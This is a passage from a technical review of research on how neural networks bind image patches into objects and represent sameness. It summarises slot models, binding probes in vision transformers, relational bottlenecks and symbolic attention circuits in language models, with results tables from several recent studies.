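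Nothing in this calculation refers to objects. The slots separated the mug from the plate because the two differ in colour, and they would have split a mug with a blue half and a white half in the same way. They would fail to separate two identical blue mugs unless the vectors also encoded position, because the mugs' patches would have the same vectors and each slot would take equal shares of both mugs.

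Training has to make the slots correspond to objects. A decoder receives only the slots and must reconstruct either the image or the features that a pretrained network computes for it. Seven slot vectors cannot store hundreds of patches separately, so the network does best if each slot covers a region whose parts can be predicted from one another. Objects are often such regions, but so are stretches of sky and pairs of similar animals.

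The designer also has to fix the number of slots in advance. Chatzisavvas and colleagues used 7 for Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs, and 25 for MOVi-E, a set of crowded computer-generated scenes. When there are more slots than objects, several slots may split one object. They therefore merged slots whose attention overlapped strongly, replacing each pair with a weighted average. They measured the result by *mean best overlap*, which divides the area shared by each true object and its best-fitting predicted region by the total area the two cover. Merging raised this score from 44.0 to 47.8 per cent on Pascal VOC, so the best region for a typical object was still a rather poor fit.

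### A probe for belonging

Ordinary vision transformers have no slots, but they may still represent which patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* with a probe that takes the activations x and y of two patches and predicts whether the patches belong to the same object. The probe outputs σ(xᵀWy + b), where the matrix W and the number b are learned and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

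The probe multiplies the two patches' activations because adding them would not be enough to tell whether the patches belong to the same object. Suppose one activation is +1 for patches of the mug and −1 for patches of the plate. The sum is 2 for two mug patches, −2 for two plate patches and 0 for one of each, and no single cut-off separates 0 from both 2 and −2. The product is 1 for two patches of the same object and −1 for a mixed pair, so a cut-off at 0 works. Self-attention also multiplies values computed from pairs of patches, so a transformer could use information in this form directly. In the experiments, probes that multiplied did much better than a probe that added.

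Li and colleagues trained the probe on ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time.

| Model | Training task | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give matching outputs for different views of one image | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | Name the main object in a photograph | 84.2% |
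| CLIP | Match images with their captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

All four models are large vision transformers, so the architecture alone does not explain the differences. DINOv2's own training included no information about where objects were. Li and colleagues suggest that matching different views of an image rewards features that stay the same across an object. MAE's score is even weaker than it looks, because a single threshold on the distance between two patches' embeddings reached 77.2 per cent.

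To test whether DINOv2 uses this information, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch's activation that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of the image. They then retrained simple classifiers to mark out categories (all the cars) or individual objects (each car) and scored the overlap with the true outlines.

| Measure | No shuffling | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
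| Overlap for categories | 44.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |
| Overlap for individual objects | 35.1% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| Error on DINOv2's training task | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

In the opposite experiment, Li and colleagues replaced this part of each patch's activation with its average over the true object. Overlap for individual objects rose to 37.0 per cent, while overlap for categories fell slightly, to 43.6. The two experiments are good evidence that later layers use the edited activations, but weaker evidence that they use them to group patches into objects. The same activations may also encode category or position, and Li and colleagues did not test an equally large shuffle in unrelated directions for comparison. They also say that they have not shown a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

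A purpose-made test picture showed two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The middle layers of DINOv2 separated the identical cars, but the later layers increasingly grouped all the red cars together. Only position codes can distinguish matching patches of the two identical cars, and a probe that predicted each patch's coordinates became much less accurate at layer 21 of 24. The network may therefore discard exact positions once it no longer needs them.

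### Nearness and category

Two patches of the same object are usually close together and always share a category. A probe could therefore score well by detecting nearness or category, without representing individual objects.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how distance affects the probe's results in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The probe's probability that two patches of one large object belonged together fell from 0.74 when they were within three patches of each other to 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. The correct answer does not change with distance, since the front and back of a bus are parts of the same bus just as much as two neighbouring patches of its door are. Smaller objects gave nearly the same curve up to the distances they allow, so the decline depended on distance rather than on object size.

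The curve fits P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c, where d is the distance in patches and c is a constant floor. On COCO, another photo dataset, c was about 0.43 and λ was about 5.5, so the part of the curve above the floor halved every 5.5 × ln 2 ≈ 3.8 patches. CLIP gave a similar curve, but in MAE the probe was close to chance at every distance.

The probe did worst on large objects, because they contain more pairs of distant patches. It recognized 97.5 per cent of same-object pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6 per cent in objects of 64 or more. It also told apart two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points less often than two objects of different classes, even at matched distances. Singal accepts that some decline with distance is expected, because nearby patches have similar features. The size of the drop also varied from 0.19 to 0.44 with the type of probe. The difficulty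 with objects of the same class is more serious, because working out which parts belong to one object requires distinguishing objects of the same kind as well as recognizing kinds.

Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, calculated how well nearness or shared category alone predicts whether a pair comes from the same object. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair (0.5 is chance). Among same-category pairs in COCO photographs, nearness alone gave an AUC of 0.79. Among pairs chosen by Li and colleagues' method, shared category alone gave 0.948. When Sabri and colleagues reconstructed the ADE20K test, only 1.0 per cent of its pairs came from two objects of the same category, so a probe could get all of those wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

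Their own test removes both cues, category and nearness. If it includes two patches of zebra A that are three rows and one column apart, it also includes a patch of zebra A and a patch of zebra B at the same displacement. The two patches in every pair share a category, and each displacement occurs equally often with either answer, so nearness gives an AUC of 0.5.

Instead of training a probe, Sabri and colleagues compared patches through quantities that the transformer already computes: its patch vectors, and the queries, keys, values and attention weights inside each head. They used labels on 102 photographs to choose the best layer and head for each quantity, then kept the choice fixed. These are the results on 1,414 COCO photographs:

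| Model | Patch vectors | Values | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.565 | 0.616 | 0.738 |
| DINOv3 | 0.602 | 0.606 | 0.765 |
| MAE | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.765 |
| CLIP | 0.611 | 0.631 | 0.746 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.594 | 0.592 | 0.625 |

In attention, queries and keys determine where a patch gets its information from, and values carry that information. In all eight models that Sabri and colleagues tested, queries and keys distinguished individual objects better than the values or the patch vectors did. In the same heads, values were better for distinguishing categories. Patches from two different zebras may therefore have similar vectors, even though they attend to different places.

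MAE did very badly with the learned probes but is joint best here. This undermines the conclusion that filling in hidden patches does not teach a network to separate objects. A probe on patch vectors can miss information that appears clearly in a few attention heads, and a test in which category agreement is so useful favours models whose vectors make categories easy to read. But none of the scores is close to 1, so the models still only partly separate individual objects once the cues are gone.

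### Attention addresses

Sabri and colleagues describe the best heads using a patch's *attention address*, the average position of the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. If a patch gives half its attention to row 2, column 3 and half to row 4, column 3, its address is row 3, column 3. In these heads, patches of the same object tend to have similar addresses that differ from those of patches in other objects.

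An address might reflect only similar appearance. To test this, Sabri and colleagues compared different body parts in 215 photographs of several people, since a head and a torso look different whether or not they belong to the same person. In DINOv2, the patch vectors distinguished same-person from different-person pairs with an AUC of only 0.651. The address reached 0.935 using two numbers, and the full pattern of attention over all 196 patches reached 0.945.

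They then pasted two identical copies of a zebra onto a background. In all nine combinations of three zebras and three backgrounds, each copy had its own address. When they moved one copy, its address shifted by 4.7 patches on average, and the other copy's by 1.0. These addresses were in layer 10 of 12, whereas the probe of Li and colleagues had stopped separating identical cars in the late layers of a larger DINOv2. So at least some heads in late layers still distinguish the two copies.

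Addresses might also differ just because patches attend to their neighbours. When Sabri and colleagues replaced the real attention with attention that depended only on distance, the AUC on held-out Pascal VOC photographs fell from 0.870 to 0.518. With attention from a different image, it was 0.523.

They traced the addresses to position information in the keys. In the DINOv2 head they studied, the average key at each grid position, taken over many images, varied smoothly with row and column. A query can use this pattern to select a region. For a one-dimensional example, suppose each key contains its position x and x². A query with weights 10 and −1 gives each position the score 10x − x², which is highest at x = 5. Changing the 10 to 16 moves the peak to x = 8. Patches of one object can therefore attend to the same region if their queries contain similar weights, even if the patches look very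 different.

A causal intervention supports this account. For each of the 215 photographs, Sabri and colleagues took a patch on person A and gave its query the position weights of a patch on person B. The patch's attention to B minus its attention to A rose from −0.50 to +0.22. Equally large changes to the query that left the position weights alone had almost no effect. Replacing the position weights also reversed the sign of this difference in six of the seven other models. But in two later heads of DINOv2, the patch still attended more to person A, so the edit changes one head's attention without making the network as a whole treat the patch as part of B.

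This mechanism depends on built-in position codes, but the network learns how its queries use them. In an untrained network, comparing queries by their position weights gave an AUC close to chance. Vision transformers can therefore learn a good deal about which parts belong to one object without slots, though a researcher needs some labelled images to find the relevant head.

Turning this information into a complete division of the image is harder. Sabri and colleagues clustered patches by their position weights and scored the groups with the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true objects and about 0 for chance. The score covered only patches that belonged to objects. On 1,587 photographs with several objects of the same category, the method scored 0.615 with DINOv2, compared with 0.289 for clustering DINOv2's final features and 0.356 for SPOT, a slot model.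 However, SPOT is built on DINO, an older network. With DINO, clustering by position weights scored 0.398, so most of its advantage over SPOT came from using DINOv2. SPOT produced better outlines on the full COCO validation set.

### Slots with unfamiliar combinations

A good division into objects is useful only if it helps with other tasks. Battaglia and colleagues expected explicit entities to help networks recombine familiar parts. If slots do the same, networks that use them should do better on tasks with new combinations. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with questions about computer-generated scenes. In one set, CLEVRTex, each object has one of eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, which makes 192 combinations. They kept a fifth of the combinations for testing and trained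 networks on scenes containing 80, 40 or 20 per cent of all combinations. The test objects combined familiar shapes, sizes and materials in ways that did not appear in training.

The dense features were the 256 patch vectors that DINOv2 computes for each image. The slot model, DINOSAURv2, condenses these features into seven slots. A small transformer then learned to answer the questions from either the patch vectors or the slots. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on unfamiliar combinations, for transformers with two and five layers.

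| Representation | Layers | Trained on 80% | Trained on 40% | Trained on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense features | 2 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Dense features, reduced to 7 vectors | 2 | 68.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 |
| Slots | 2 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 |
| Dense features | 5 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Dense features, reduced to 7 vectors | 5 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 |
| Slots | 5 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| True properties of every object | 5 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |
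| Question without the image | 5 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |

With two layers, slots did better throughout. With five layers, dense features did better when the training scenes were varied, and slots did as well or better when they were not. The rows with reduced features control for size. For these, an attention layer condensed the dense features into seven vectors without making the vectors compete as slots do. The condensed vectors did worse than slots in every case, so the slots' advantage does not come only from their smaller size. Simple clustering into seven groups did much worse still.

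Of the three sets, CLEVRTex was the most favourable to slots. On the other two, slots scored between 0.3 points worse and 1.6 points better than dense features with a two-layer transformer, and between 3.5 points worse and 0.4 points better with a five-layer one. Slots also compared better with dense features when there were fewer training images. On a set of scanned household objects, dense features with the five-layer transformer overtook slots only with all 40,000 training images. On a set of vehicles with varied training scenes, dense features needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots' best score, and with three times as much they finished 3.5 points ahead.

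These comparisons count the computation for answering questions but not for training the slots. Kapl and colleagues trained a separate slot model on each synthetic dataset, so the slots had already adapted to that kind of image, while DINOv2 had not. This extra training matters less when the slots are reused for many tasks. The comparisons also put the slots at a disadvantage by using only seven, which was too few. With eleven, the five-layer transformer scored 85.7 per cent after the most varied training, which removed the advantage of dense features on that set.

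Separating objects perfectly does not ensure that a network will recombine their properties. In the row with true properties, the transformer received a perfect list of objects. After training on a fifth of the combinations, its accuracy was 76.2 per cent on unfamiliar ones, compared with 99.6 per cent on familiar ones.

### Slots with large language models

Kapl and colleagues' question-answering networks were very small by current standards. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected slots and dense features to pretrained language models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, trained each combination on the same collection of images and instructions, and tested them on photographs. The results below are for one of these language models, Vicuna-7B. The model has to say whether an object is present in the first test, answer questions that combine several properties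 or relations in the second, and locate an object from a description in the third.

| Representation | Object present (POPE) | Combined questions (GQA) | Locating objects (RefCOCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 dense features | 86.8% | 63.1% | 67.4% |
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 82.6% | 56.8% | 35.5% |
| FT-DINO slots | 82.3% | 56.5% | 45.1% |
| GLASS slots | 82.4% | 56.8% | 39.7% |

All three slot models start from DINOv2 features, so the slots have lost something that the features contained. The loss does not seem to come mainly from having only seven slots for a photograph. When Dey and colleagues raised the number for FT-DINO to 64 and then 144, its score on POPE rose by about one point and its score on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, hardly changed.

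They then kept each slot's region but replaced its vector with the average of the DINOv2 features in that region. Both versions use seven vectors and divide the image the same way, so any difference comes from how the slot model encodes a region. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could name an object's category from its vector.

| Representation | MME score | POPE | Category correct |
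|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 1,510 | 82.6% | 62.8% |
| Averages over the same regions | 1,537 | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| FT-DINO slots | 1,436 | 82.3% | 49.1% |
| Averages over the same regions | 1,614 | 83.0% | 61.2% |
| All DINOv2 patches | 1,661 | 86.8% | – |

Dey and colleagues conclude that encoding an object as a slot loses information. This is clearly true of FT-DINO, but DINOSAURv2's slots were almost as good as the region averages, so the loss is not inherent in slots. In the table, FT-DINO's slots scored 224 points less than the full set of patches on MME. Averaging over regions accounts for 46 of these points and the slot encoding for the other 178. On POPE, averaging accounts for 3.8 of the 4.5 points lost. It may be impossible to tell whether a small object is present once its patches are averaged into a large region.

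Good regions still helped. FT-DINO divides images more accurately than DINOSAURv2, and averages over its regions scored higher on all three general tests where Dey and colleagues compared the two. Only the grouping of patches differed, so this is evidence for the original motivation behind slots.

Dey and colleagues also report that dense features represent belonging better than slots do. On COCO photographs with at least five objects, a same-object probe on DINOv2 features was right about 79 per cent of the time for small objects, compared with 70 per cent for FT-DINO's slots. For large objects, the slots did better, at 75 per cent against 71. The comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on human-drawn outlines, while the slot models found their regions without any. The test also did not remove the category cue that Sabri and colleagues criticized.

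### Why the two comparisons disagree

Both studies include DINOSAURv2, so the choice of slot model cannot be the whole explanation. They differ in much else:

| | Unfamiliar combinations | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Computer-generated scenes with 3 to 6 objects | Photographs |
| Slot training | Separately for each kind of scene | Once, on general collections of images |
| Network that answers | 2 or 5 layers, trained from scratch | Pretrained, up to 7 billion weights |
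| Questions | Mostly about listed properties, with at most 106 possible answers | Open-ended, including text, depth and location |
| Test | Combinations absent from training | Standard benchmarks |

In the synthetic scenes, seven slots are enough for six objects and a background, and the questions concern only a few properties of each object. A photograph may contain twenty objects, and a question about it may concern a distant sign. Slots discard detail in both cases, but the detail lost from the synthetic scenes was mostly irrelevant to the questions.

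The studies agree that stronger networks benefit more from dense features. In the synthetic scenes, after the most varied training, slots led by seven points with a two-layer network but trailed by three with a five-layer one. With the Qwen2.5 language models, the lead of DINOv2 features over FT-DINO's slots on GQA grew from 4.6 points at half a billion weights to 8.2 points at 7 billion. A small network benefits from having the grouping done in advance, whereas a large one can do more of the grouping itself and use the extra detail. This fits the pattern Sutton described, in which built-in structure helps until more computation becomes available.

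Neither study tested large language models on deliberately withheld combinations, so slots might still help there. Dey and colleagues also mention a concurrent study by Krishnakant Singh and colleagues, which found slots competitive with dense features in vision-language models, considering how few vectors slots use. A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable in an application that must process many images with little compute.

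### Learning from outlines

Slots and dense features are both attempts to find objects without labels that show where they are. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that segmentation models, which learn from images with outlined objects, have largely solved this part of the problem. The paper compares the two approaches on scenes of scanned objects against realistic backgrounds, with 3 to 10 objects each in MOVi-C and 11 to 23 in MOVi-E. The scores are mean best overlap.

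| Model | Type | MOVi-C | MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinosaur | Slots | 34.5% | 24.2% |
| FT-Dinosaur | Slots | 44.2% | 29.9% |
| HQES | Segmentation | 65.4% | 63.8% |
| SAM | Segmentation | 73.5% | 69.7% |

The gap is largest in crowded scenes. It is narrower on the adjusted Rand index (79.3 for HQES and 73.3 for FT-Dinosaur on MOVi-C), but Chatzisavvas and colleagues avoid that measure because it favours models that lump objects together. SAM learned from 11 million images and HQES from 151,000, so a dataset as large as SAM's was not essential. Neither segmentation model had trained on the MOVi scenes.

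Once a system has outlines of the objects, it can cut out each one, put it on a grey background and encode it separately. This also prevents the features of different objects from mixing. Rubinstein and colleagues used this method to classify objects against misleading backgrounds. On one such test, accuracy was 78.5 per cent with HQES outlines and 71.5 per cent with FT-Dinosaur's. The system still has to choose which cut-out object to classify, which they describe as an unsolved problem. One of the two selection rules they studied uses the correct label, which would be unavailable in practice.

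Segmentation models learn which parts make up one object from many thousands of examples in which the objects are already outlined, so they do not show that a network can discover this unaided. They do not need a slot for every object to learn it, however. A general segmentation model trained on such outlines is currently the most reliable source of a list of objects for a graph network.

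## Sameness: whether two things are alike

Even a perfect list of the objects in a scene doesn't show which of them match. Infants notice matches early. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), Marcus and three colleagues played babies two minutes of three-syllable sentences. Some babies heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". When the researchers then played both patterns with new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", the babies attended longer to the pattern they had not heard before. Because the syllables in both test patterns were new, the babies must have learned which positions matched.

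Sameness can hold between any two items, including items the learner has never seen, so memorizing pairs is not enough. A learner that memorizes every ordered pair of 100 symbols has 10,000 answers, 100 of which are "same". One new symbol adds 201 pairs (one with itself and two with each old symbol, one in each order), and the learner has no answer for any of them.

Marcus concluded that the babies had learned a rule about variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first", and that standard networks could not learn one. In the simplest version of the argument, each syllable has its own input units. After training on "ga" and "ti", the weights for "wo" are still random, so the network has learned nothing about whether one "wo" matches another. The weights for a tenth planet are likewise still random in a perceptron trained on nine.

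### Same or different shapes

The first tests with images seemed to support Marcus. In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes in a picture were the same. The networks tended to memorize the training pictures and did not learn a relation that carried over to new shapes. One likely obstacle is that convolutional networks combine information from distant shapes only in their deeper layers.

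Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Support Relational Reasoning in the Same-Different Task?*, used much deeper convolutional networks, called ResNets, which had already learned to classify more than a million photographs. They also made nine new versions of the task, including ones with arrows, polygons and randomly coloured shapes. The networks could now judge new pictures of the kinds they had trained on, but did much worse on other kinds. On a version made of lines, ResNets with 50 and 152 layers did no better than guessing.

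*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) compared a ResNet with a vision transformer. Some copies of each started from random weights, while others were pretrained to classify photographs or pretrained on captioned images with CLIP. Each network then trained on 6,400 pictures of one kind: squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes or photographs of objects. None of the objects in the test pictures had appeared in training.

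Starting from random weights, neither architecture did better than chance on squiggles. With CLIP pretraining, the vision transformer was almost always right on new objects of the kind it had trained on. The table gives its median accuracy over five runs on all four kinds.

| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
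| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Training on squiggles gave nearly perfect transfer, though one of the five runs did much worse. Training on photographs did not transfer to squiggles at all. Two photographed objects can match in colour and texture as well as shape, so a network can learn to compare colours instead of shapes. Squiggles differ only in shape, so a network trained on them has to compare shapes.

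Tartaglini and colleagues checked this by showing the networks pairs that matched only in some respects. After training on coloured shapes, the CLIP transformer answered "same" for 89 per cent of pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes. After training on shapes filled with plain grey, it did so for 2 per cent of those pairs. After the same grey training, however, it answered "same" for 47 per cent of pairs with the same colour and shape but different textures. The training examples included no such pairs, so they did not show which differences mattered.

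The "same" pairs in all four sets were also identical pixel for pixel, which might have let a network match small patches without comparing whole objects. Tartaglini and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,024 realistic rendered scenes of three-dimensional objects on a table, each turned to a random angle. The CLIP transformers judged 80 to 90 per cent of the scenes correctly without training on such scenes, and no other combination of architecture and pretraining transferred consistently.

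Both the architecture and the pretraining seem to have helped. After training on squiggles, the ResNet with CLIP pretraining averaged 83.9 per cent on the other three kinds, compared with 97.8 per cent for the transformer. The experiments do not separate the effect of CLIP's larger set of training images from that of its captions. CLIP learned from 400 million images, while the classifiers learned from 14 million at most, and CLIP's captions may have contained phrases such as "two of" or "the same".

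In 2025 a change of training method was enough. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to the small networks of Kim, Ricci and Serre. They used ten versions of the task, the nine from Puebla and Bowers and an older one. With ordinary training, networks with two, four and six convolutional layers all stayed near 50 per cent on most versions. The researchers then gave the same networks the same pictures, but used a form of meta-learning:

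1. A copy of the network receives between four and ten labelled pictures, all with one kind of shape, and takes a learning step on them.
2. The copy then judges three more pictures of that kind.
3. The procedure changes the original network's weights so that a copy that takes the same step would do better on those three pictures.

A change that only helps with the first few pictures doesn't raise the score, because the score depends on the others. The six-layer network became almost perfect on all ten versions, while the two-layer network still did no better than guessing on most of them. Gupta and colleagues also left each version out of training in turn and tested the six-layer network on it. Accuracy was about 95 per cent or higher for seven of the ten. It was lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, but still higher than the ResNets' accuracy.

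The pictures and the architecture stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the architecture alone did not cause the earlier failures. The test on left-out versions may slightly overstate how well the network generalises. If the test followed the same format as training, the network could practise on a few labelled pictures of the new shapes before answering, a chance the conventionally trained networks did not have.

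### Passing on only the comparisons

A designer can also prevent a network from memorizing items. In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) describe a family of networks in which one part encodes and compares the items, then passes only the results of the comparisons to the layers that work out the answer. They call this restriction a relational bottleneck.

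Take the sequence dog, cat, dog, and let the network encode a dog as (1, 0) and a cat as (0, 1). The dot product of two codes is 1 if the items match and 0 if they do not. Comparing each of the three items with all three gives a three-by-three matrix, shown here with the one for dog, cat, cat:

| Item | ABA: similarity to items 1, 2, 3 | ABB: similarity to items 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
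| Second | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Third | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

Suppose a plane is encoded as (0.6, 0.8) and a car as (0.8, −0.6). Each has a dot product of 1 with itself, and their dot product with each other is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The sequence plane, car, plane produces the same matrix of dot products as dog, cat, dog. Later layers that have learned to recognize ABA from animals will also recognize it from vehicles, because their input is identical.

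Learned codes are rarely this tidy. If the code for a cat were (0.6, 0.8), its dot product with the dog's code would be 0.6, and the matrix would differ a little from one pair of animals to the next. The later layers would then receive some information about the items themselves, and they would have to learn to tell a match from a near match.

In one experiment that Webb and colleagues review, networks learned such patterns from a set of 100 objects. Most architectures did well when all the objects appeared in training, but only a network with a relational bottleneck generalized when trained on five objects and tested on the other 95. The architectures that failed included a transformer and the relation network of Santoro and colleagues. The relation network also works on pairs of objects, but its pairwise function is a general perceptron, which can pass on details of the objects themselves.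 The bottleneck network could learn some patterns from as few as four examples, while standard networks needed thousands.

The Abstractor builds the same restriction into a transformer. In ordinary self-attention, the values come from the items, so when the third item in dog, cat, dog attends to the first, the result is a vector about dogs. The Abstractor also computes queries and keys from the items, but its values are learned vectors that do not depend on the items. The simplest version has one such vector for each position, so a three-item sequence uses s₁, s₂ and s₃. If attention goes only to matching items, the third item receives (s₁ + s₃)/2 in an ABA sequence and (s₂ + s₃)/2 in an ABB sequence, whatever the items are. These outputs can serve as symbols for the roles A and B.

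Because queries and keys use different learned matrices, the score of item 1 against item 2 can differ from the score of item 2 against item 1. The Abstractor can therefore represent relations such as "greater than", which a plain similarity score cannot. It learned a sorting task much faster than a transformer.

A bottleneck helps only if the comparisons suit the task. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, compared a perceptron with a bottleneck, a plain perceptron and a transformer on three puzzles about points in a plane. The perceptron with the bottleneck needed the least computation to find which of five points best matched a sixth, and to find the outlier in a round cluster. In the third puzzle, where all the points but one lay along a line, a perceptron that read its answer straight from the dot products failed completely. Adding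 two layers after the dot products solved the problem, so the dot products did contain the necessary information. The plain perceptron solved all three puzzles with less computation than the transformer. However, all the networks had an unlimited supply of new examples, which Tong and Pehlevan acknowledge favours architectures with weaker biases.

### A circuit in a language model

Large language models have no such bottleneck, but at least one has learned something similar. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, two complete ABA or ABB sequences and the first two items of a third. The items were arbitrary English tokens, different in each sequence. The model completed the third sequence correctly 95 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues traced this ability to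 three groups of attention heads, which can be illustrated with the prompt "dog cat dog, tree lamp tree, pen cup":

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, work at the last item of each complete sequence. At the second "tree", they attend to the first "tree" and mainly pick up its position in the sequence, which marks the item as an A.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in intermediate layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each complete sequence and predict that another A comes next.
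3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, attend to the item that has the role A in the unfinished sequence and retrieve the word "pen".

The first group works much like an Abstractor, but nobody designed it to.

Yang and colleagues tested this account with causal interventions. They paired sequences such as "dog cat dog" and "cat dog dog", which end in the same word but follow different rules. Copying the relevant heads' outputs from one prompt into the other shifted the model towards the answer that the other rule would give. The word at that position was the same in both prompts, so the change must have come from its role. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to switch off almost all of the least relevant heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

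The symbols were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. The test words also came from the model's vocabulary, so the experiment shows that the model can apply a rule to new combinations of familiar words. Marcus's objection concerned items a network has never been trained on.

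Transformers also start with two features that could help. Dot products measure similarity, and the queries and keys that determine where the model attends are separate from the values it retrieves. Yang and colleagues did not settle how much of the circuit depends on these features.

### Varied data and plain perceptrons

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to test whether the architecture mattered at all. Taylor Webb had previously led the review of relational bottlenecks and co-written the study of Llama. Each prompt contained one complete sequence and the first two tokens of another, such as "A₁ B₁ A₁ A₂ B₂", and the network had to predict the sixth token (here A₂).

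Their standard transformer, configured like GPT-2 Small, developed symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama but applied the rule differently. The two tokens of the unfinished sequence started in separate parts of the final position's activations, one for each role. Over successive layers, the network rotated these activations according to the rule until the correct token was in the part it reads its answer from.

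To measure how far a network relied on an abstract code for the rule, Li and Webb averaged its activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. They then took a new ABA prompt and, without changing its tokens, subtracted the first average from the network's activations and added the second. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the answer the other rule required. A network that had memorized particular tokens should not respond to this edit, because the averages contain no information about which tokens are in the new prompt.

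They varied the diversity of the training data in four ways and measured the flip rate when a model first reached 95 per cent accuracy.

| What they varied | Least diverse | Flip rate | Most diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
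| Tokens restricted to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

In the last row, a restricted token appeared only as an A or only as a B during training. Models trained this way were almost always right on prompts that kept to the restriction, so their accuracy on those prompts would not have revealed that they lacked the abstract code. Models trained with two rules and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, all restricted, failed when Li and Webb swapped the A and B roles, but models with large vocabularies passed.

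Longer training could make up for a small vocabulary. Models with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens first found a solution based on simple statistics of the tokens, and their flip rate rose sharply only long after their accuracy had levelled off. A transformer with 0.5 million weights, instead of 86 million, skipped the first stage. When the models reached the accuracy threshold with 50 tokens, the flip rate was 96 per cent for the small model and zero for the larger one. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

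Li and Webb then removed the features of the transformer that seemed most useful for symbols, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The flip rate stayed at 100 per cent when each position had its own perceptron weights, and also when queries, keys and values all used the same matrix. It averaged about 90 per cent when a small perceptron replaced the dot product. Finally, they trained a multilayer perceptron, with no attention, on all the tokens at once, and it reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs. As in the transformer, the rate fell as they restricted more tokens to one role.

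The perceptron reached its highest accuracy after about 40,000 training steps and the transformer after about 20,000. Each step used 24 prompts, so the perceptron had trained on roughly 960,000 prompts by then and the transformer on roughly 480,000. The transformer did not necessarily need less computation, because it used most of its 94 million weights for each of the five tokens, while the perceptron used its 17 million weights once per prompt.

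A second task required the networks to link names with properties. In the prompt "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the right answer is "tall". Feng and Steinhardt had found that pretrained language models use shared identifiers for such links. Li and Webb edited the activations at the final name to swap the code for "first pair" with the code for "second pair", and counted how often the answer switched to the other property. It switched 100 per cent of the time in both the transformer and an eight-block perceptron. In the tests of data diversity, the rate fell to 44 per cent when each token could appear only as a name or only as a property, and to 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens.

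The results are strong evidence that varied data can produce an abstract code for a rule without attention. The evidence about the perceptron is less specific than the matching percentages suggest, because it has no separate vector for the third token, so Li and Webb edited its whole hidden state at every block. These edits show that the perceptron uses a code for the rule that does not depend on the tokens, but they do not show where the code comes from or how the network applies it. Li and Webb describe the perceptron's mechanism as an open question.

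### Symbols absent from training

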